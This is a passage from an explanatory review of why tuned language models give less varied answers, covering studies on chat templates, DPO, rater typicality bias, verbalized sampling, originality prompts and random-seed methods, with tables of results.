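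"Sure! Happy to help." may also work so well because web text now includes many chatbot replies, and a base model trained on them may imitate a chatbot when given a chatbot's opening. In that case, some of the favourites would have come from the instruction tuning of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the others and may have been trained on more instruction-like text. They did not search the models' training data, so they cannot say where the favourites came from. However, the three example metaphors produced much the same concentration without any assistant phrasing, so imitation of chatbots is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

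The evidence for the causal claim is also limited to five metaphor topics and one fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters. The tuning set had fewer than a thousand examples, and most conditions tested only one added metaphor per topic. Requests for metaphors also have stock answers that are centuries old, so the results may not apply to requests for business ideas or stories.

### Taking the chat format away

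If an assistant-like opening makes a base model's answers less varied, removing such cues from a tuned model should make its answers more varied. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* using the chat template, the markers that chat software puts around each message to separate the user's words from the assistant's. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full template and as bare text, without changing the models.

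Replies to the bare request, sent without the template, were more varied in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. For Llama 3 8B on one set of short stories, the average distance between replies (one minus their cosine similarity) was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, 1,024 requests for a random news item produced mostly science stories when the template was used and a broad mix of subjects when it wasn't. The template also lowered the entropy of the next-token probabilities early in the reply, so the model settled on a direction sooner.

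Yun and colleagues then removed the template in steps. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout increased variety only a little. Plain labels for the user and the assistant increased it more, but the answers were still much less varied than with the bare request. Any sign of a conversation seems enough to bring back part of the assistant's behaviour.

Dropping the template made replies more varied but lowered their quality, a trade-off that often occurs with sampling settings too. On a small Llama model that Yun and colleagues had tuned themselves, the score on school arithmetic fell from 39% to 24%. On a set of general questions, the templated replies also scored higher with a reward model. The diversity scores did not filter out poor answers, so some of the extra variety may have come from them.

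The researchers avoided this drop in quality when they tuned the same small model on the same instructions without any chat markers. That version scored 44% on arithmetic and did better than the templated version on the general questions. Its replies to creative writing prompts were almost as varied as the original tuned model's replies to bare requests, although most of the advantage disappeared on two sets of short stories. Developers can use this approach, but most users cannot, because a chatbot's software adds the template automatically.

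### The case against DPO

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a different conclusion about which stage matters most. They took 53 story prompts from Reddit, each with fifty stories that people had written before language models were common. To get base models to write stories at all, they gave them the first twenty tokens of a human story to continue. All five tuned models produced less varied stories than their base versions, and the chat template usually reduced the variety further.

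Peeperkorn and colleagues repeated the test on two generations of Olmo models after each stage of training. Instruction tuning reduced variety, DPO reduced it considerably more, and the final reinforcement learning changed it little. DPO may have this effect partly because of typicality bias, human raters' tendency to prefer familiar text.

The disagreement with Fortier and colleagues is partly due to method. Peeperkorn and colleagues compared tuned models with a base model, while the stage-by-stage table above starts only after instruction tuning. The human openings also made each of the fifty stories start differently, and led the base model to continue a human's story rather than an assistant's reply. If assistant-like text is what brings out a base model's favourites, the base model should look varied in this setting.

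Peeperkorn and colleagues also used the base model's variety in a sampling method, conformative decoding. At each step the tuned model first selects a set of plausible tokens with top-p at 0.95. The software then scores every token in that set by averaging the log-probabilities from the two models:

score = ½ log P_tuned + ½ log P_base.

If the tuned model gives "river" a probability of 0.90 and "thief" 0.09, while the base model gives them 0.40 and 0.30, the method lowers the ratio between the two words from 10 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. The method made the stories significantly more varied for four of the five models with no apparent loss of quality, but the gains were modest. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety in training. The method requires running both models at once, with access to their probabilities.

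*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed three versions of Olmo 3 from the same base model. They averaged the distance between replies over fifteen tasks and expressed each change as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Version | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
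| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, with its two source models, lost most of its variety immediately, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version started from the tuned Think model and went through another round of instruction tuning on data from more sources. It regained some variety, then lost much of it during DPO. Whether instruction tuning or DPO appears responsible for the loss therefore depends partly on the earlier training data. The two versions still ended up with nearly the same variety, so the broader data affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost overall.

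RL-Zero skipped both stages and kept nearly all of its variety, but its stories improved much less. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the other two versions.

### When quality counts

Shypula and colleagues, like Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, measured variety only among usable answers. Their conclusion about the effects of training was the opposite of most earlier work's. They rewrote 108 programming problems so that each described the input but left the program's purpose open, and collected 32 programs per problem from each model. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs.

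One version of their measure divides the number of distinct valid programs by the total number generated. Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all distinct, and a preference-tuned model writes 24 valid ones, 12 of them distinct. The base model scores 0.25 and the tuned model 0.375, even though half of the tuned model's valid programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Preference-tuned models produced more usable variety than base models or models with instruction tuning alone, but among valid programs they produced more duplicates than the instruction-tuned models.

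The same reversal appeared for creative writing, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity. Stories from preference-tuned models were much more alike when the researchers ignored quality, but more varied when they accounted for it. That result depends heavily on the judge because the measure multiplies the difference between two stories by both of their quality scores, so a rough but original story from a base model could lose most of its credit.

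Training removes more useful variety on some tasks than on others. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety across all answers with the loss among correct ones. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% of the loss remained once they removed the wrong answers, so most of what training had eliminated was mistakes. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% remained. A one-line metaphor is probably closer to the second case, since even a base model can complete "time is" with something usable. Removing the few failures would do little to explain why so many of the other answers compare time to a river.

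## Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Preference training uses people's judgments, so a habit that many raters share could make every model trained on those judgments give less varied answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters share a typicality bias: when two answers are equally good, they tend to prefer the more familiar one. The paper also proposes a prompt to counter the effects of this bias. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five and the probability of each. The prompt could work even if the explanation were wrong, so each needs its own evidence.

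### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The explanation starts with the reward, the score that preference training tries to increase. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log P_base(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is. P_base is the probability that the base model assigns to the answer, used as a measure of how typical the text is. α is the strength of the bias, and would be zero if raters did not care about familiarity. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt.

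RLHF also keeps the model close to where it started. It maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are the same, so a larger β allows less change. This problem has a known solution, which DPO also relies on:

P_tuned(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

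The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the reward into this formula turns the typicality term into a power of P_base. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears in the rescaling, leaving

P_tuned(y | x) ∝ P_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so the trained model's probabilities for them are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gap in probability between common and rare answers.

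Suppose α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, which gives γ = 6.7. If the base model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two metaphors that raters consider equally good, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5 to the power 6.7, or about 15. The trained model then gives the first metaphor 94% of the time and the second 6%. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 0.15, except that it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens, so raising the temperature can't simply reverse it.

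### Do raters prefer typical text?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and computed each answer's probability under a base model. They then fitted a model to predict which answer in each pair was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both highly statistically significant. When an answer's advantage in typicality grew by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

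They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This check is weaker because it did not control for correctness. The ratings in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so they are not evidence about human taste.

A preference for typical text therefore seems real, but two correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. Some of the estimated α could then reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

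A bigger problem is that the effect may be small for long answers. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer fit uses the average per token. If the bias acts on the average, the exponent for an answer of n tokens becomes 1 + α/(βn), assuming the competing answers are equally long. With the same α and β, the 60/40 split becomes 94/6 for a one-token answer, 65/35 for ten tokens and 61/39 for a hundred. The measured α therefore supports the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that typicality bias is strong enough to make stories or poems collapse.

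A small difference in quality, which the assumption of equal quality rules out, can produce the same result without any preference for familiarity. With β at 0.1, a true reward just 0.2 higher multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival by about 7.4, which turns an even split into 88/12. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a study of models that simulate survey respondents, makes the related argument that when training rewards each answer on its own, the optimal strategy is to repeat the single best answer. It suggests rewarding groups of answers instead.

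These explanations are compatible, but they call for different changes to training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that if raters' taste is the cause, collecting more ratings won't help, because a larger sample contains the same bias. It also reports that collapse is not inevitable, and that a model's output can be more varied than the text it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

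### A typical list is different from a typical joke

Zhang and colleagues' method still lets a tuned model give its most typical reply, but changes what that reply contains. Suppose a model has collapsed so far that it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If asked for a joke, it gives the same joke every time. If asked for five jokes, it gives the same list every time, but the list contains five different jokes, and picking one at random gives each a 20% chance. If the reply also includes each joke's probability, software can pick common jokes more often than rare ones, much as the base model would.

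The paper includes a proof that a reply with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution. The proof assumes that the reply lists every possible answer with its correct probability. It doesn't establish that the model will write the correct probabilities, and a reply with five jokes doesn't list every possible joke.

For a small set of answers, though, models can do this surprisingly well. Zhang and colleagues asked for all the US states with a probability for each, averaged the probabilities over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state's name appears in about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence, where lower means closer, was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. It was 0.44 for a plain list, which treats all fifty states equally. When the models were asked for one state 500 times, it was about 15 for GPT-4.1 and 16 for Claude, because the answers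 were mostly a few states such as California and Texas.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar gap with travel destinations. Three hundred requests for a single destination produced two different ones, while one request for a distribution of destinations produced 35. The models can evidently produce many more answers than they give when asked for one at a time.

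The stated probabilities are less trustworthy on harder questions. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models mostly state their confidence in an answer as between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Confidence that an answer is correct is different from the probability of a joke, but the same rounding and overstatement could easily affect both.

### Poems, stories and jokes

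The published prompt asks for five responses, each with a numeric probability. It also tells the model to sample at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, follows unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prompt on 100 poem openings, 100 story openings and 100 joke topics. Each method produced thirty answers per request, which took thirty calls with direct prompting and six calls of five answers each with the list methods. Diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity, expressed as a percentage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality out of 100. The table averages the results over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes, with quality in brackets.

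| Task | Direct prompting | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (61.9) | 18.3 (61.2) | 21.9 (61.0) |
| Stories | 22.3 (59.7) | 29.6 (56.9) | 34.7 (56.5) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (84.0) | 57.5 (83.9) | 62.5 (82.8) |

Asking for probabilities raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with direct prompting. In the paper's examples, five direct requests for a joke about cars produced the same joke about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. Three directly prompted stories that had to begin "Without a goodbye" were all about a woman called Elara who vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the same opening led to stories about a friend emailing about a move to Patagonia, the last star dying and a DJ collapsing behind the turntables.

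Quality falls slightly on average, but the change varies by model. GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 48.7 to 41.5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 60.6 to 69.7, though that rise is a little suspect because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge. A version of the prompt that asks the model to reason first made Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems both more varied and better. With GPT-4.1, it gave much more variety (25.6) but lowered quality further, to 60.5.

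Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. The individual results are less consistent. On poems with the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1 mini (4.6 points versus 6.4).

Zhang and colleagues compared direct prompting, plain lists and verbalized sampling on poems, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Verbalized sampling had the best balance of diversity and quality on both models, and changing the temperature improved it further. Asking for longer lists, up to twenty answers, also increased diversity but somewhat reduced quality.

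### What preference training leaves behind

Zhang and colleagues also ran the poem test on Tülu 3 70B after each stage of training. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct prompting, diversity was 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout, or two-thirds of the base model's score. Lists requested without probabilities also became less varied as training went on.

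The second step, DPO, fits the explanation well, because it learns from preferences and halved the variety of single answers while barely changing the variety of verbalized ones. But instruction tuning had already reduced variety by 24.6 percentage points, compared with 10 for DPO. Instruction tuning uses no preference ratings, so a bias in those ratings can't have caused that earlier loss. The people or models that write the example answers may also favour typical text, but the HelpSteer test covers only raters.

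Fortier and colleagues tested the same family of models stage by stage and found the same order of events. In their test, though, DPO removed only about a third of the variety the larger Tülu model still had, compared with about half on the poems. Their base-model experiments suggest that some favourites exist before any tuning. If so, typicality bias would strengthen those favourites rather than create them.

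The loss of variety during instruction tuning also matters for the derivation, which assumes that preference training starts from the base model. Developers normally start from the instruction-tuned model, which is already less varied, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the trained model close to it. So even removing the bias from the ratings completely would not restore the base model's variety.

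A score of 30% also doesn't show that verbalized sampling has recovered the base model's own poems, because two sets of poems can be equally varied and have nothing in common. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) suggests that the prompt leaves some variety unused. It resets selected layers of a tuned model to their values from before tuning, which changes the model's probabilities directly. On questions with many correct answers, the modified models gave more varied answers than the ordinary tuned models, even when both received the verbalized sampling prompt, and precision stayed high.

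### How much comes from the list alone

Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, achieves about two-thirds of the gain in the table above on poems, 59% on stories and 85% on jokes. The pattern is similar for questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. Among a hundred answers, direct prompting produced 10% of the correct ones on average, plain lists 64% and lists with probabilities 67%.

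Part of the list's advantage comes from the way the test pools answers. Suppose a model returns the same five unrelated jokes in each of six calls. The thirty answers form 435 pairs, and 360 of them contain two different jokes, so the average difference is 83% of the maximum. But the Vendi score would be only five, the number of distinct jokes, and across-session diversity would be zero. The real lists did vary between calls, but an average over all thirty answers doesn't measure how much.

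The sources of the improvement look different when people judge the answers. Raters scored pairs of answers from the same method from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct prompting | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced 1.10 of the total gain of 1.18, and asking for probabilities added little. The list had almost no effect on stories, where the probabilities added 0.30. One possible reason is that direct prompting often repeats the same joke, which a request for five different jokes prevents. Direct requests for stories already gave somewhat different plots, so there was less repetition to remove.

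The difference for jokes is large enough to take seriously. The evidence for the other tasks is weaker because each task used a single model and thirty pairs per method, and for eight of the ten topics only one person rated each pair. Raters also agreed least on poems, where they had to judge rhythm and imagery.

The stated probabilities probably contribute little to the increase in diversity. The creative writing tests kept all thirty answers and never used the probabilities to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues also tried seven ways of defining the number, including a percentage, a confidence score and a perplexity (which is lower for more likely text). All of them increased diversity, and none was clearly best.

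A test with simulated conversations supports the same conclusion. Models played people whom a persuader was asking to donate to charity, and Zhang and colleagues compared their donations with those of real participants. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, direct prompting scored 0.39 and plain lists scored 0.29. Verbalized sampling scored 0.25 when the software chose each reply according to the stated probabilities, and 0.20 when it chose at random. Using the probabilities therefore brought no visible benefit, though the two versions also differed in who set the number of candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

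The extra variety more likely comes from the wording around the numbers. Asking the model to sample from the whole distribution, or from its tails, encourages answers that it would otherwise leave out. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the probability limit in the prompt step by step from 1 to 0.001, diversity generally rose on all three writing tasks.

The extra variety can also improve training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions with each method, and trained three small models on the questions. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions from direct prompting, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

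### Plain lists in later comparisons

Two 2026 papers independently compared verbalized sampling with plain lists, and neither found a consistent advantage from asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured "diversity coverage", the total quality score of all the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. They used 92 open-ended requests, such as one for a funny joke, and collected up to 200 answers to each.

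With GPT-4o, a plain request to list all possible answers reached a coverage of 24.8%, and also asking for probabilities lowered this to 19.6%. With the system prompt from the verbalized sampling paper, coverage was 17.5% with probabilities and 16.9% without. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with smaller differences. On GPT-4o, the way the prompt asked for a list therefore mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities.

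Liu and colleagues also compared single answers with lists on a larger set of user requests, with a model picked at random for each. Fifty answers included about 14 distinct ones when each call asked for a single answer and about 28 when it asked for a full list. Lists lowered average quality, as scored by a reward model, from 4.9 to 3.7. On the 92 requests, answers in lists were about a third as long as single answers, and later answers in a list tended to be worse.

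*Gacha Decoding* tested newer models and counted only answers that scored at least 95% of the average quality the same model reached with direct prompting on the same request. The table gives Vendi scores for the answers that passed, out of 256 per request. The story scores are averages over eight features, such as setting and tone. The image scores are computed from pictures that an image generator made from the models' descriptions.

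| Model and task | Direct prompting | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, chat | 1.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, stories | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, images | 3.0 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5, chat | 1.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5, stories | 5.3 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5, images | 2.8 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

Both kinds of list beat direct prompting in every comparison, which confirms the main practical claim on models built after Zhang and colleagues ran their tests. Plain lists did better on chat and images, and lists with probabilities (verbalized sampling) did better on stories. Before the quality filter, plain lists were ahead on Claude's stories too, at 9.7 against 8.3, but only 19% of their stories passed, compared with 47% from verbalized sampling.

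List length may explain part of this. *Gacha Decoding* attributes the strength of plain lists partly to carefully tuning the number of answers per list and partly to asking for many more answers per request than earlier work did. A long list gives more distinct answers to a short question, but when the task is to write stories, it leaves less room for each one.

The same paper tested how much the differences between separate lists depend on random sampling. With greedy decoding, the chat score for verbalized sampling on the open model GPT-OSS 120B fell from 6.1 to 3.8. The story score fell almost to zero because the text often turned into nonsense. Asking for probabilities makes the answers within a list differ, but token sampling still limits how much the lists differ from one another.

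Someone who wants a single answer also has to pick one from the list, and the model does this poorly. In one version of Gacha Decoding, Claude Opus 4.8 listed options for each decision about its reply and then picked one "at random" itself. It favoured options near the middle of its lists, and its chat score was 5.3, compared with 10.6 when a random number generator picked.

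## Instructions to be original, and random seeds in the prompt

Asking for a list gets variety by requesting several answers at once. Someone who wants only one answer might instead ask for an original one. This may get them an unusual answer, but it won't make answers more varied across users if everyone who asks gets the same one.

Suppose ten people ask for a metaphor about time and all get a river. They ask again, adding "be original", and all get a moth. Each answer is now more novel, meaning further from the usual answers, but the set is no more diverse than before. With embeddings, the difference looks like this:

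average ‖y − r‖² = ‖m − r‖² + average ‖y − m‖²

Here r is the vector of the usual answer, the y's are the vectors of the new answers, and m is the average of the y's. The left side measures novelty, and the last term measures diversity, or how spread out the new answers are. An instruction can therefore raise novelty by moving all the new answers away from r without changing their spread.

This can easily happen because the new instruction is the same in every call. If the model answers "river" 90% of the time when asked plainly and "moth" 90% of the time when asked to be original, its answers are just as concentrated in both cases.

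### Ten prompts about a plastic bottle

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for creative uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the request and sent each version to each model 100 times. Every response was a list of ideas. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each response.

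| Prompt | Mean originality | Ideas per response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.49 | 58 |
| One example (dispensing yarn) | 3.48 | 50 |
| "Be bold, be weird, be clever" | 3.88 | 55 |
| Avoid generic ideas | 3.81 | 24 |
| Think step by step first | 3.46 | 61 |
| "You are the most creative person on the planet" | 3.89 | 20 |
| Reworded request | 3.63 | 63 |
| No titles or colons | 3.51 | 46 |
| Same information in another order | 3.59 | 55 |
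| Spelling mistakes | 3.48 | 56 |

The three prompts that explicitly pushed for unusual ideas did best, while step-by-step prompting and the example made no real difference. The small gain from rewording may also have come from a push for unusual ideas, since the new wording asked for ideas that "go beyond typical uses". The effect also depended on the model. The creative persona raised Grok 4.1's score from 3.52 to 4.39, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 3.39 to 3.51.

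Across responses, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in originality, the prompt for 36%, and repeated sampling of the same prompt on the same model for 11%. Particular pairings of model and prompt accounted for the remaining 12%. The prompt accounted for only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas, and repeated sampling for 34%.

These percentages describe how much the scores varied, not how much the ideas varied. Two responses can have the same average score whether their ideas are identical or completely different, so the 11% doesn't show that a model repeats itself, and the 36% doesn't show that a better prompt makes a set of ideas more varied.

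Haase and colleagues separately measured the share of ideas whose exact wording appeared only once in the dataset. This share was lowest for the prompt that banned titles and colons, 5.9 percentage points below the plain request. Models often introduce an idea with a short title and a colon. Without this format, they repeated the same short sentences, and more than a hundred ideas were exact duplicates of common ones such as building a miniature greenhouse. Haase and colleagues conclude that restricting the form also restricted the ideas.

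Some of that loss is probably only in the wording, because a greenhouse with a title is the same idea as a greenhouse without one. The researchers also found lower semantic diversity for this prompt, which supports their explanation, though wording affects such measures too. Exact matching can greatly overstate variety. It counted 99.5% of GPT-5.1's roughly 150,000 ideas as unique, but a plastic bottle does not have that many different uses, so many of them must be the same idea in different words.

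### "Think outside the box" against formal creativity methods

Designers and engineers have developed many procedures for getting past obvious ideas. In *IDEAFix*, an ICML workshop paper, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether these procedures also help language models. They wrote 25 prompts, many of which walk the model through an established method, such as TRIZ, a problem-solving method for inventors; C-K theory, which alternates between concepts and knowledge; or SCAMPER, a checklist of ways to change an existing thing. Other prompts were short requests to "think outside the box" or to include "wild, futuristic, or playful directions".

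Five models answered each prompt with a list of ideas for each of 81 design tasks, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. An idea's novelty was its distance from the nearest idea that ordinary prompts had produced for the same task. Diversity here means within-session diversity, the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour in the same list. The table shows results for one plain request, the best of four prompts written specially for language models, and the strongest version of each formal method.

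| Prompt | Ideas per list | Novelty | Novelty of top five | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 24.2 | 0.468 | 0.586 | 0.433 |
| Best prompt written for models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.633 | 0.460 |
| TRIZ | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.597 | 0.465 |
| C-K theory | 10.1 | 0.496 | 0.555 | 0.487 |
| SCAMPER | 11.7 | 0.494 | 0.554 | 0.456 |

Carichon and colleagues conclude that simple prompts beat elaborate methods on novelty. Simple prompts did beat C-K theory and SCAMPER, but one TRIZ prompt had the highest average novelty of all 25 prompts. The simple prompts lead on the novelty of their top five ideas, but that measure favours long lists, because the top five of 24 ideas are a more select group than the top five of nine. Short lists have the advantage on diversity, because an idea in a long list is more likely to closely resemble another.

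The fairest comparison is between the plain request and the best prompt written for models, because both produced lists of about the same length. That prompt raised novelty by 0.057 and diversity by 0.027. Asking for wild ideas therefore spread the ideas out a little, but it did more to move them away from the usual ones.

In another part of the experiment, Carichon and colleagues added adjectives to the design tasks, some typical of the subject and some surprising. Surprising adjectives made the ideas more novel but less diverse. This makes sense because if the task were to design a haunted ticket office, every idea would involve ghosts, so the ideas would be unlike ordinary ticket offices but similar to each other.

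Whatever the prompt, ideas from different companies' models still overlapped heavily, and most involved digital technology. The study used no human raters, so it doesn't show whether the more novel ideas were any good.

### Telling separate calls to stand out

An instruction can also mention the other answers. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, sent twelve requests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 150 times each. The requests were for eight-sentence stories, unusual uses of everyday objects, and slogans. The ordinary prompt asked for a novel and appropriate response. A second version added that the response should "stand out from other responses that might be generated". No call included any other call's answer, so the model had to predict what the others would be.

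The extra sentence increased the average distance between answers by 0.06 for Claude, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5.4, and used only about 10% more tokens. Automatic quality scores also rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. Those scores are weak evidence of usefulness because they mostly measure creativity, and the one for slogans measures how rarely a slogan reuses common phrases.

Telling a model to be original is easy, but it helps only a little. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a model that avoids the most obvious answer may just give the next most obvious one. Even if every call correctly identifies a river as the most common choice, they may all choose a thief instead.

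Showing the model real answers from an earlier round worked better. The researchers collected 150 answers, then asked for 150 new ones. Each new call included its own earlier answer and those of one or two other calls, and told the model to stand out from them. In the best version for each model, the average distance rose by 0.21 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.13 for Gemini. For GPT-5.4, this took 3.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt, counting the first round.

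Answers varied much more when each call included different earlier answers than when every call included the same ones. Ibrahim and colleagues grouped the answers by meaning, measured how evenly they were spread across the groups, and counted how many answers each method needed to match the spread of all 150 ordinary ones. About seven were enough when each call included different earlier answers. Calls with only the sentence about standing out needed 18 answers, and calls that all included the same three earlier answers and asked for one that stood out from them needed 24.

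The shared examples illustrate how one instruction can move every answer in the same direction. All 150 calls had the same three answers to avoid, so they tended to produce similar alternatives. Telling the model to stand out from those examples made its answers slightly less varied than showing them without comment did.

Assigning different directions to the calls had a similar effect and used fewer tokens. In one planning request, the model proposed five broad directions, and the software gave each direction to 30 calls. Together with the sentence about standing out, this increased the average distance by 0.25 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.13 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 used 1.6 times the ordinary number of tokens. This method takes more than one prompt and is close to staged prompting, because the model sets out its options before writing any answers. The planning request ran at a temperature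 of 0, so another user with the same task would probably get the same five directions.

### Random words before the question

Separate calls need something that makes them different, and random text is an easy way to provide it. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) put a random word before questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They asked four models 100 such questions, 100 times each. Without the random word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the median question with 100 lists of ten different items, but only 16 distinct items appeared across all the lists.

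The random word raised this to 18. Among the other models, Mistral Large went from 21 to 26, Amazon's Nova Pro from 31 to 33, and the small Gemma 3 4B from 18 to 35. The differences were statistically significant but mostly small. In another test on Gemma, ten random words worked no better than one. The prompt gave the models no reason to use the word, so a capable model could ignore it.

### String Seed of Thought

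Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, make the answer depend on the random text. Their prompt asks for three things:

1. The model writes a complex string of random-looking characters.
2. It reasons about the request and uses the whole string to make its choices.
3. It gives one final answer.

Suppose the model has five candidate metaphors, numbered 0 to 4, and writes the string "k7Q". Computers store characters as numbers, and these three are 107, 55 and 81. They add up to 243, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the model uses metaphor 3. If the last character had been R, the sum would have been 244 and the model would have used metaphor 4.

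The method helps because a strong preference for rivers doesn't affect the choice of characters. The characters needn't be perfectly random either. Let d be the distance between the distribution of one character's remainder and an even distribution, where 0 means perfectly even. If there are M options and n independent characters, each with the same d, Misaki and Akiba's proof limits the unevenness of the final choice to at most

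(√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d)ⁿ.

The proof for this simple case assumes that M is prime. With five options the first factor is 1, so if d is 0.25, ten characters reduce the limit to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Small amounts of randomness in each character combine to make the choice nearly even, as long as d is below a half.

The method works well for simple choices. When asked to pick heads or tails with equal probability 100 times, DeepSeek-R1 missed an even split by 25 percentage points on average. With the string, it missed by 6 points, close to the 5 points for a real random number generator. On a harder task with nine options, strings of about 24 characters worked best. Shorter strings contained too little randomness, and longer ones probably led to more arithmetic mistakes.

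The method can fail if the model takes a shortcut. QwQ-32B started 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. In 50 of the 1,000 responses, it used only the first character to choose between heads and tails. Of those 50 strings, 45 started with 7, and the model chose tails for 43 of them.

For open-ended requests, the model has to generate the options itself. Misaki and Akiba found that DeepSeek-R1 usually listed some possible answers and used the string once to pick one. For creative requests, it more often made a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details. A story template with five settings, five characters and five problems can give 125 combinations, while a list of five metaphors gives at most five answers, however random the choice is.

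### Results on NoveltyBench

Misaki and Akiba tested open-ended requests with *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts that have many good answers. They collected eight answers to each prompt from DeepSeek-R1. The main score is the number of distinct answers, with equivalent answers counted as one (*Creative Preference Optimization*, 2025). A second score, utility, also accounts for quality by modelling a user who may ask for another answer. The table shows results for the benchmark's 100 hand-picked prompts.

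| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give a different answer each time | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Paraphrased requests | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Temperature raised from 0.6 to 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Random string supplied by software | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Random string written by the model | 6.19 | 5.92 |

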